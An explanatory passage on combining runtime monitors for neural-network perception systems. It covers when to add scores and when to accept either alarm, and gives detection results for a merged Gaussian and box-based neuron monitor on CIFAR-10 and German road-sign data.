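If two monitors measure the same hazard in different ways, adding their scores works best. If they monitor different hazards, an alarm from either should count, because requiring an alarm from both would miss most hazards that affect only one score. The gains from combining monitors shrink when they tend to raise false alarms on the same inputs, and disappear if their scores are identical.

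The two runway monitors of Dario and colleagues detect different hazards. The operating-limits monitor and the OOD monitor each rejected about a fifth of ordinary images, but only 4.7% were rejected by both. Rejecting an image only when both monitors reject it would remove most of these rejections, but the system would then accept an ordinary-looking image taken from far outside the permitted approach path.

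Designers can also merge two methods into one score. *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces* (Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues, 2024) combines two monitors that check a network's neuron values. One checks each neuron separately against its typical range. The other, the box monitor, accounts for how neurons vary together but is sensitive to outliers. The merged monitor first groups neuron values into clusters, then calculates typical ranges within each cluster.

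The team set every threshold to flag 10% of the ordinary images that the network classified correctly. On CIFAR-10, the single-neuron monitor caught 10.8% of the network's errors on ordinary images, while the merged monitor caught 21.7%. On German road signs, the rates were 41.1% and 49.9%.

Detection on CIFAR-10 roughly doubled, but from a starting point no better than flagging 10% of images at random. In the same study, a monitor without clusters, related to the Mahalanobis distance, caught 24.2%.

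Jadhav and colleagues got a similar result when they added their failure score to a Mahalanobis novelty score on one set of simulated tasks. The sum had an AUROC of about 0.79, compared with 0.75 for the failure score alone and 0.81 for the novelty score alone.
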